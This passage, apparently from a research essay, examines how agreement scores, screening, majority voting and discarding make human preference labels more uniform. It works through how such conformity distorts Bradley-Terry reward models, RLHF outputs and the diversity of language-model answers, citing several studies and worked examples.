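Stiennon and colleagues were cautious about their method. They thought researchers could reasonably decide what makes a good summary, but that researchers' labels would probably be the wrong standard where people disagree about how a model should behave. For those cases, they recommended hiring people from the groups the model would affect.

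### Recent practice and AI judges

*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviews what OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba published about their models over about three years. Chalkidis found that the companies mostly explained what kind of comparisons they collected but gave limited information about how they selected and trained the labelers, and that they disclosed less about human feedback in their more recent work. Outsiders therefore have little basis for estimating how many labelers at these companies see an agreement score today.

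More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions labeled the public dataset *HelpSteer3-Preference*, with three to five of them judging each comparison independently. The researchers looked at the three judgments that agreed most. If even those differed widely, the researchers excluded the comparison from reward-model training because they thought it was too subjective or some labelers had missed something important. They still published these comparisons, so other teams can study the disagreement.

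Selecting the three closest judgments also raises agreement automatically. With only two options, at least three of any five labelers must agree, even if all five choose at random. *HelpSteer3-Preference* used a finer scale, so the effect is weaker there, but agreement would still be higher among the three closest judgments than among all five.

Companies have also replaced some human labels with the judgments of AI models. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) kept human feedback for helpfulness but used AI feedback, guided by written principles, for harmlessness. Chalkidis reports that developers have since relied increasingly on model-generated data. It is hard to say what share of preference labels still comes from people.

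*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes one way to divide labeling between people and AI models. Its researchers found AI models more efficient and reliable than their human annotators on mathematics and coding questions. People using AI tools also did better than people alone, by 87% to 81% on one measure and 77% to 76% on another. The advantage was mainly on objective tasks. But different AI models had strong biases of their own, and even trained people often couldn't say confidently which response was better.

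If AI judges take over the questions with checkable answers, the remaining human work will contain more close calls, where an expected answer is hardest to justify. AI judges can also become a source of expected answers. A labeler who sees a model's verdict before choosing is like an exam marker who can see the first marker's grade.

### A bonus for clear answers

Checking preference labels against an expert's is expensive. *How Humans Help LLMs* calculated that, even under optimistic assumptions, an expert would have to inspect between 100 and 500 of a labeler's answers to assess her reliably in three of four preference datasets. If a labeler does 1,000 comparisons a week and the company assesses her weekly, experts would have to check 10% to 50% of her work, so the company might as well hire them to do the labeling.

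Close comparisons cause most of the difficulty. In the example below, the expert's choices split the same way as the public's, 95–5 on the clear item and 60–40 on the close one.

| Labeler | Matches the expert on a clear item | Matches the expert on a close item |
|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% |
| Reads carefully and reports her own preference | 90.5% | 52% |
| Always picks the likely favorite | 95% | 60% |

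To tell the careful labeler from the coin flipper with a 5% risk of error either way, a company needs about a dozen clear items or several thousand close ones. The labeler who predicts the favorite scores higher than the honest one on both kinds of item, but on close items only she does much better than chance. Rewarding agreement on close comparisons would therefore mostly reward prediction.

This is a good reason to follow Liu and colleagues, who want gold items to have clear answers. They select the comparisons on which an existing reward model is most confident, and suggest that experts then check the selection. On most of six datasets, the model agreed with the human labels more than 90% of the time on the most confident tenth of comparisons. They recommend using a few dozen to about 100 gold items. However, reward models are trained on earlier labels, so if earlier labelers conformed,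 their habits could end up in the answer key.

Liu and colleagues base a contract on these items. The company first announces a base wage, a bonus and the result that earns the bonus. The labeler then decides how carefully to read, weighing the likely pay against the effort.

More gold items measure a labeler's performance more precisely, but this also lets her put in less effort. Suppose she needs 80% correct to earn a bonus. With 20 gold items, a labeler who usually gets 85% right would miss the bonus about 17% of the time, so she has a reason to aim higher. With 500, she would almost always pass, and could relax to 83% and still pass about 97% of the time. Liu and colleagues proved that because labelers adjust their effort this way, adding gold items reduces the uncertainty about the bonus much more slowly than in ordinary statistical testing.

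A pass mark can reduce the pressure to conform, since a labeler safely above it gains nothing by matching more often. *How Humans Help LLMs* found that pay that rises steadily with the score approaches the ideal outcome faster as the number of checks grows. But this pay would reward every additional match, including those that come from guessing.

Liu and colleagues tested their gold items on 90 people recruited through the research site Prolific. They compared the new items with an older type of check that tells people to choose a particular option. People who answered every gold item correctly did better on the ordinary comparisons than people who missed at least one, and this gap was larger for the new items than for the old checks.

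The new items therefore seem better at identifying good labelers, but the experiment doesn't show that they made anyone more careful. "Accuracy" on ordinary comparisons is also a doubtful measure, because in a preference dataset it can only mean matching some earlier judgment. A labeler could score well by having conventional tastes or by guessing the expected answer well.

*How Humans Help LLMs* proposes a check that needs no expected answer. The company shows a labeler some comparisons twice and counts how often she makes the same choice. She gains nothing by learning what other people prefer, and a labeler with unusual tastes can score as well as anyone else. However, the method relies on careful people rarely changing their minds, and in the small experiment described earlier they repeated only 68% of their choices. A labeler who always picked the longer response would repeat 100% of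 hers. A project that paid labelers for consistency would remove the pressure to match others, but it could push them toward simple rules.

### Labelers' accounts of the work

Few preference labelers seem to have described publicly how agreement checks affect them. The most direct account is from a Google rater who told the Guardian about bullying in consensus meetings. These meetings put more pressure on a rater than an agreement score does, because she has to defend her answer to a particular person and they can't finish until one of them changes their answer. A company that holds such meetings could limit the damage by keeping the ratings both raters gave before they met.

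CWA quotes another worker at the contractor GlobalLogic, who evaluated AI writing, as saying "I am treated like a robot". The worker was complaining about working conditions, not agreement checks, but someone who feels this easy to replace has little reason to risk the job over an unpopular rating.

All 19 InstructGPT labelers who answered an anonymous survey said the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do, and about 90% thought the pay was fair. In the union's survey, by contrast, few workers found the metrics for staying in good standing completely clear. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a labeler can understand the task without knowing what would lose her the job. Neither survey is likely to be representative. OpenAI's was voluntary and was run by the people the labelers worked for.

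Some workers want stricter checks. Liu and colleagues quote a Reddit user who claimed to have earned almost $2,000 on the labeling platform Outlier and complained about people who tried to cheat the system, then protested when they lost their place and didn't get paid. Removing agreement checks could be unfair to labelers who read every response if careless ones earned the same.

### Steering people on purpose

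A method that trains on people's preferences has to assume some rule by which they turn what they value into choices. If people follow another rule, its results will misrepresent what they value. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to get people to follow the assumed rule instead of changing the rule in the software.

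Participants learned a simple driving game in which each move lost one point, a coin earned one point and reaching the goal earned 50. They then compared pairs of short paths. They could prefer the path that collects more points, or the path with less "regret", which is the one that comes closer to the best possible play.

The two rules can rank the same paths differently. Suppose a car starts ten moves from the goal. Path A goes three moves in the wrong direction and collects two coins, for a total of −1. Path B goes three moves toward the goal and collects nothing, for a total of −3. Path A has more points so far, but the car on path A now needs 13 moves to reach the goal and will finish with 36 points, while the car on path B needs seven and will finish with 40. If no other coins are worth collecting, path B has no regret and path A has a regret of 4.

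The researchers randomly assigned people to a control group or to a group that they steered toward one of the rules.

| What the researchers changed | People per group | Choices moved toward more points | Choices moved toward less regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed each path's points or regret | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people to apply the rule | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught the rule in one game and tested it in another | 10 | Yes | No |
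| Reworded the question | 9 | Slightly | No significant change |

In the first experiment, participants' choices moved toward the numbers on the screen even though nobody told them to use those numbers. The researchers think learning to calculate regret tired people out, which would explain why the training didn't carry over to a new game. They also replaced the question "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

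A follow-up with ten people per group shows that trying to steer people toward one rule for choosing can move them toward another. The researchers added tunnels that moved the car to a random place, so a good decision could have a bad result. They asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to get people to judge each path by where it was likely to leave the car. Choices did not move significantly toward that rule, but they moved significantly toward the regret rule.

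These experiments are good evidence that a display, a lesson or a few words can change recorded preferences. They are much weaker evidence about conformity, because participants never saw an agreement score or other people's choices. Participants also had no personal tastes to give up, since the researchers had told them what everything in the game was worth. Those who learned a rule practiced it with feedback, as OpenAI's summary labelers did, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the feedback from that of the lesson.

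Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite research by Treiman and others, which found that people often changed their answers when they believed an AI system would learn from them. They sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach the system a norm they thought it should follow. Preference labelers generally know that a model will learn from their answers, so some may report what they think the model should do instead of what they like, even if nobody scores them.

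### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned preference labelers to see or not see their agreement scores. Stiennon and colleagues gave feedback as part of a larger process and had no comparison group without it. Liu and colleagues compared types of gold items but did not vary whether people learned their results.

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) studied whether labelers notice when an experimenter swaps the answer they chose for one they rejected. The labelers failed to notice, which psychologists call "choice blindness." This fits the argument by Ghafouri and colleagues that many labels don't record a settled opinion. A labeler who doesn't notice the swap might also readily accept that the expected answer was better, but that is different from knowingly giving an answer she disagrees with to protect her score.

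A labeling company could run the missing experiment by adapting the test suggested earlier, in which one reviewer favors short responses and another favors long ones. It would randomly assign new labelers to three groups and give them all the same comparisons. One group would get no feedback. After each comparison, the second group would learn whether they had matched a panel that tends to prefer short responses, and the third whether they had matched a panel that tends to prefer long ones.

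If the choices of the two feedback groups moved apart, each toward its own panel, the feedback would be changing the recorded preferences. The company would need about 1,600 independent answers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gap, such as 50% choosing the longer response in one group and 55% in the other. Answers from the same person are not independent, so the company should recruit many labelers for a short time instead of a few for months.

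As with the medical examiners, a final batch that labelers believed nobody would score could then show which labelers had come to share their panel's taste and which had only been trying to match it.

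## What conforming labels do to preference data and reward models

Nobody knows how many preference labelers conform, but we can calculate how a given number of them would affect the data. It is harder to estimate how much of that effect would reach the finished AI model. Companies also remove disagreement in other ways, and some disagreement is only noise.

### The same opinions, different labels

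Suppose a company asks a large group of labelers to compare two condolence notes, and 60% prefer note A. If everyone answers honestly, A gets 60% of the labels.

Now suppose half of the labelers report whatever they think the majority prefers, regardless of their own view, and they correctly guess A. The other half still split 60–40, so A's share is:

0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 60% = 80%

Only 20% of the labelers have given an answer they disagree with, because most of those who conformed preferred A anyway.

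Agreement rises too. Two labelers picked at random agree if both choose A or both choose B:

- Honest labels: 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%
- Conforming labels: 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%

A manager would see agreement improve by 16 points, although no opinion had changed.

A reward model learns from these labels, usually through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for turning paired comparisons into scores. Each response gets a reward, *r*, and the difference between two rewards determines how likely a labeler is to prefer one response to the other:

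probability of preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. Training adjusts the rewards until the predicted probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. For a single pair that many people have judged, the best fit is:

*r*A − *r*B = ln (A's share / B's share)

The honest labels give a gap of ln(60/40), or 0.41. The conforming labels give ln(80/20), or 1.39, more than three times as large.

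The size of the gap matters when the company trains the language model. In a common form of RLHF, the language model earns more for responses with high rewards but pays a penalty for moving away from its original behavior. If training reached the mathematical optimum, the odds of A over B would be:

new odds = original odds × e^(reward gap / *β*)

Here *β* is the strength of the penalty. If the model originally wrote A and B equally often and *β* is 1, after training it writes A 60% of the time with honest labels and 80% with conforming ones. If *β* is 0.25, the figures are 84% and 99.6%. Weak penalties can therefore turn a modest majority into nearly uniform output even if every labeler is honest, and conformity strengthens this effect. Real training usually stops short of the optimum, so these figures are only a rough guide.

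### Guessing the wrong majority

Conforming labelers can also guess wrong about which response is popular. Suppose only 40% of labelers prefer A, but half of all labelers report A because they believe it is the popular choice. If the other half report their own preferences, A gets 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 70% of the labels. The reward gap should be −0.41 but comes out as 0.85, so the reward model gives the higher score to the response that most people like less.

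This can happen even when far fewer than half the labelers conform. If a share *c* of them report A whatever they think, and 40% of the rest choose A, then A gets *c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.4 of the labels, which is more than half once *c* exceeds one sixth.

Feedback may not correct the mistake. If the company scores labelers against each other, A is already the majority answer because of the wrong guess, so labelers who guessed A learn that they matched, and those who honestly report preferring B learn that they missed. An answer key based on honest preferences would correct the mistake, but the company would need to collect those preferences without the pressure to match.

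### Screening, voting and discarding

Preference data can also become more uniform without anyone changing an answer, for example when a company screens out labelers who disagree, as OpenAI did when it hired people who agreed with its researchers. If 100 honest labelers split 60–40 and a company dismisses 25 of the 40 who prefer B, the remaining 75 split 60–15, or 80–20. Agreement is again 68% and the reward gap 1.39, so nobody could distinguish these labels from the conforming ones by looking at them. The company could distinguish them with an unscored batch, because labelers who had conformed would go back to 60–40, while the screened group would still split 80–20.

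Majority voting has a similar effect. If three honest labelers judge each comparison and the population prefers A 60–40, A wins the majority vote about 65% of the time. If the labelers conform and split 80–20, A wins about 90% of the time. With hundreds of voters, A wins nearly every time in both cases, so the difference between the two splits disappears from the training data.

A company may also discard comparisons on which labelers disagree. If it keeps only those on which three labelers all agree, 28% of 60–40 comparisons pass when labelers are honest (0.6³ + 0.4³) and 52% pass when half of them conform. Conformity therefore lets more divisive comparisons through a filter meant to remove them. Of the 60–40 comparisons that pass, 77% are labeled A when labelers are honest and 98% when half conform.

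| Cause | What happens to a preference for B | How the company could recover it |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity | The labeler doesn't record it | Ask again without scoring |
| Screening | The labeler leaves the project | Collect answers from the people it turned away |
| Majority voting | The company records it but doesn't train on it | Train on the individual votes |
| Discarding | The company drops the whole comparison | Put the comparison back |

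### How one dataset treats disagreement

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset from the chip company Nvidia that combines voting and discarding. Three to five people judged most comparisons on a scale from −3 (response 1 is much better) to +3 (response 2 is much better). They could not call the responses equally good, because the researchers wanted to discourage noncommittal answers.

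As with *HelpSteer3-Preference*, the researchers kept only the three closest labels and dropped a comparison if even those differed widely, here by more than two points. This removed 10% of the comparisons. They then averaged the three labels, rounded to the nearest whole number, and dropped the 22% of samples that came out as zero.

Weighted kappa rose from 0.489 for the raw labels to 0.843 after the first stage and 0.878 after the second, although the labelers had not changed any answers.

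One conforming answer can decide whether a comparison stays in the data. Suppose the three labels are −1, −1 and +1. They average −0.33, which rounds to zero, so the researchers discard the comparison. If the third labeler had instead guessed the other two's answer and given it, all three labels would have been −1, and the comparison would have entered the training data as a unanimous slight preference.

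The dataset was still useful despite the discarded disputes. In October 2024, a reward model trained on it scored 94.1% on RewardBench, outscoring more than 140 others. But RewardBench tests whether a reward model gives the higher score to the response that the benchmark's creators consider better. It probably wouldn't reveal the loss of minority preferences, because it doesn't test whether the model can detect disagreement among people.

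### Evidence that disagreement carries information

Before RLHF became common, researchers had questioned merging labels. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) compared individual labelers with the majority on eight tasks, such as recognizing emotions and hate speech. For disgust, 27 of 82 labelers had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority. About a third of the 1,481 people who labeled sentiment also agreed very little with the majority. White labelers agreed with the sentiment majority somewhat more than Black labelers did (average kappa of 0.42 versus 0.37), but the researchers found no significant difference by gender or politics.

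Some of these people may just have been careless. But agreement scores are calculated in essentially the same way, so a project that dismissed everyone with a low score would have lost a third of its labelers on these two tasks.

Stronger evidence that disagreement isn't only noise is that knowing who a labeler is helps to predict her answer. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, trained a model to predict how offensive each person would find a piece of text on a scale from 0 to 4. With only the text, its predictions were off by 0.88 points on average. When it also had the person's demographic details and answers to a short survey about online experiences, the error fell to 0.69. Its error in predicting how widely labelers' ratings would vary also fell by a third.

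Both studies are about labeling text that people wrote, but the same issue arises in comparisons of AI responses. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two preference datasets in which several people had judged each comparison. Labelers disagreed about which response was better, with at least one of them feeling more than slightly about it, in 39% of the comparisons in one dataset (MultiPref) and 24% in the other (HelpSteer2). The researchers read samples of these disputes and noted the apparent causes, allowing more than one for each:

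| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in the responses | 14% | 24% |

The researchers concluded that most disagreements came from differences in taste or interpretation rather than labeling mistakes. They inferred these causes, since the labelers didn't explain their choices for this study. If the researchers are right, conformity would be especially damaging here, because length and format are also among the easiest clues for guessing what other people will choose.

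Zhang and colleagues then trained Bradley-Terry reward models to see whether the models could distinguish divisive comparisons from clear ones. The table shows the average probability that each model gave to the response it scored higher, on new comparisons from MultiPref.

| Labels used in training | Labelers mostly agreed | Labelers disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label only | 79% | 80% |
| Every labeler's answer | 67% | 66% |

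Training on every answer made the reward model less confident overall, but no better at identifying the comparisons people disagreed on. In the condolence example, the probability a reward model would learn from the conforming labels is also 80%. Ordinary training can evidently produce this much confidence on divisive comparisons even when labelers don't conform.

If an ordinary reward model already loses the difference between a close vote and a clear one, conformity among labelers that widens an existing majority may do little further harm. Conformity to a mistaken majority is more serious because it changes which response wins.

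Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models that predict a range of scores for each response, and these were better at recognizing divisive comparisons. On a measure of this ability where guessing scores 0.5, the ordinary model scored 0.46 on MultiPref and one of the new models scored 0.62. Both predicted individual preferences correctly about 66% of the time. These models can learn about disagreement only if labelers record it, so better methods like this would make honest labels more valuable.

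The same is true of a method in *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), which groups labelers who tend to agree and gives each group its own label. Across 40 datasets on sentiment, emotion and hate speech, the method generally worked better than training on one majority label. However, the researchers measured success against majority labels, so the results don't show how well the method represents minorities.

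### Mixed agreement and better reward models

Disputed comparisons may also help a reward model learn. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested this with OpenAI's comparisons of Reddit summaries. They trained a reward model on each of four sets of 2,000 comparisons: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with a mixture that matched the full dataset, and one selected at random.

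The mixed set produced the most accurate reward model and the low-agreement set the least accurate. The mixed set also led to the best summaries, judged by word overlap with human-written ones. The high-agreement set's one clear advantage was in factual consistency. On a separate collection of news summaries, its reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.75 with experts' ratings of factual consistency, compared with 0.35 for the mixed set's model. The mixed set's model matched experts' ratings better on coherence (0.54 compared with 0.35) and relevance (0.74 compared with 0.51).

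Gooding and Mansoor suggest that people agree when one summary is obviously better, so a reward model trained only on those comparisons may learn superficial differences. This is a good argument against discarding every disputed comparison. It is weaker evidence about conformity, because the researchers selected comparisons and didn't change how people labeled them. The random set also resembled the mixed one, and the experiment covered only summaries. But if labelers conform, close comparisons look like clear ones, and a team can't tell which to include in a mixed set.

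### When disagreement is noise

The argument for removing disagreement is that much of it doesn't reflect anyone's opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues found that some labelers contradicted themselves on identical or nearly identical material. One labeler scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 for harmfulness and a reworded version 0. When prompts had the same meaning but different wording, 17% of people's paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

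This noise skewed the ratings, because the more inconsistent half of the labelers rated content an average of 13 points out of 100 less harmful than the other half did. Removing the most inconsistent people could therefore flip the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

These flips don't show that the new verdicts were better. In a simulation with five labelers per prompt, compared with using everyone, using only the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, but using only the less consistent half also changed it on 11. Inconsistency is measured by how much a person's ratings vary among prompts on the same theme, compared with that person's ratings in general, so someone who carefully distinguished mild requests about weapons from dangerous ones could look less consistent than someone who called all of them harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown whether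 filtering labelers this way improves a reward model.

Labelers with no preference complicate the condolence example. Suppose 40 of 100 labelers prefer A, 20 prefer B and 40 have no preference.

| What the undecided labelers do | A's share of the labels |
|---|---|
| Choose at random | 60% |
| Guess that most people prefer A | 80% |
| Leave the project | 67% |

The first two figures are the same as before, but this time nobody is hiding an opinion. Among people who have a preference, 67% prefer A, so random answers understate its popularity and guesses overstate it. A check that removed the undecided labelers would improve the data.

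An agreement score is a poor tool for this. When undecided labelers choose at random, a labeler who prefers A matches a randomly chosen colleague 60% of the time, an undecided labeler 50%, and one who prefers B 40%. A company that dismissed people with low scores would lose those who prefer B before those who choose at random. Over many comparisons, most people are sometimes in the majority, so the harm would fall mainly on labelers whose tastes are often unusual. The repeated comparisons described earlier would work better because they don't penalize unusual tastes.

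Discarding disputed comparisons isn't a precise way to remove noise. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 graduate students judged 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's data. Two students judged each pair, once by comparing the responses and once by rating each response separately. Dropping the most disputed comparisons, about one in eight, raised agreement (weighted kappa) from 0.43 to 0.72. But disagreement about a pair in one format correlated only weakly (0.2) with disagreement in the other, so a company would have discarded largely different pairs depending on which format it used. Some of this instability is probably due to chance, because each pair had only two judges.

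### How many labelers a comparison needs

With few labelers, the majority vote is often wrong even when everyone votes honestly. If 60% of people prefer A, a random group of five will favor B about 32% of the time, and a group of 25 about 15% of the time.

In *Building better AI benchmarks* (2026), Google researchers Korn and Welty asked how many people should judge each item when a test compares two AI systems. They used simulations based on real ratings of toxicity, safety and other subjective qualities to look for test designs that would give the same result if repeated. The usual one to five raters per item were often too few, and reliable results often required more than ten. Adding items was generally better than adding raters for checking whether an AI system matches the majority, but capturing the range of opinions required more raters.

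This may explain why two earlier studies seem to disagree. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, on a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 responses per item could make results more reproducible. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating more documents once ranked systems more reliably than rating half as many twice. But that study compared only one rating with two, and it aimed to produce a stable ranking, not to show how opinion was divided.

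The number of raters needed per item also depends on whether researchers account for raters' habits, such as a tendency to call many comments toxic. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for these habits, the best number rose from 9 to 20 for a set of toxic comments and from 40 to 100 for a set of chatbot conversations.

These studies concern tests of AI systems, and a company training a reward model might choose differently. Adding labelers also can't correct for conformity, and it makes the company more certain of the wrong answer. In the example where 40% prefer A but 70% report it, A wins the majority 84% of the time with five labelers and 98% with 25.

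Conformity can even persuade researchers that they need fewer people. *PainterBench* (2026), a test of drawings by AI models, sets the number of raters from ρ, the correlation between two people's ratings of the same drawing. To reach a reliability of 0.75 for the average rating, it needs

number of raters = 3 × (1 − ρ) / ρ

rounded up. If ρ is 0.2, the formula gives 12 raters. If pressure to agree raised ρ to 0.4, it would give only five, although the extra agreement contained no new information about the drawings. Researchers should therefore estimate ρ from people who work independently and don't see an agreement score.

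### Uniform answers from AI models

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) found that language models give similar answers to open-ended questions, as one would expect if conforming labels made models more uniform. The researchers gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each, and measured how similar the answers were on a scale where identical texts score 1. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models wrote an identical motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

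Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these figures exaggerate the problem. Answers to the same request tend to resemble each other, and between 20% and 32% of pairs that expressed different ideas still scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the similarity remains unexplained. Neither team measured how similar people's answers to these requests would be. Schaeffer and colleagues did confirm that some answers dominate. When they asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the responses compared it to a river. They also found that changing the prompt reliably produced more varied answers, so the models could still produce alternatives.

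Preference labels may not be responsible when a model's answers are too uniform. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) measured the variety of answers after each stage of training. The Think model lost most of its variety when it learned to imitate example answers, before it trained on any preferences. Its sister model, Instruct, lost most of its variety during preference training. Labels could have contributed to the loss in Instruct, but they can't explain the earlier loss in Think. Models can also be too varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some give answers that are more varied than the text they should resemble.

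Labels can also make a model's answers more uniform when no labeler conforms. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites research showing that labelers tend to favor responses to which a language model assigned a higher probability before preference training, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Labelers may simply like familiar wording. A reward model that learned this honest preference perfectly would still steer the language model toward conventional answers.

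Jiang and colleagues leave the cause of the similarity open, and none of these studies compares labelers who saw an agreement score with labelers who didn't. The experiment suggested for preference labelers could be extended to do this. A company would have two groups label the same comparisons, one with agreement feedback and one without, and train a separate reward model on each group's labels. It would then train two copies of a language model, one with each reward model, and measure how varied their answers were. If the copy based on the feedback group's labels gave more uniform answers, that would be direct evidence that agreement feedback affects the finished model.
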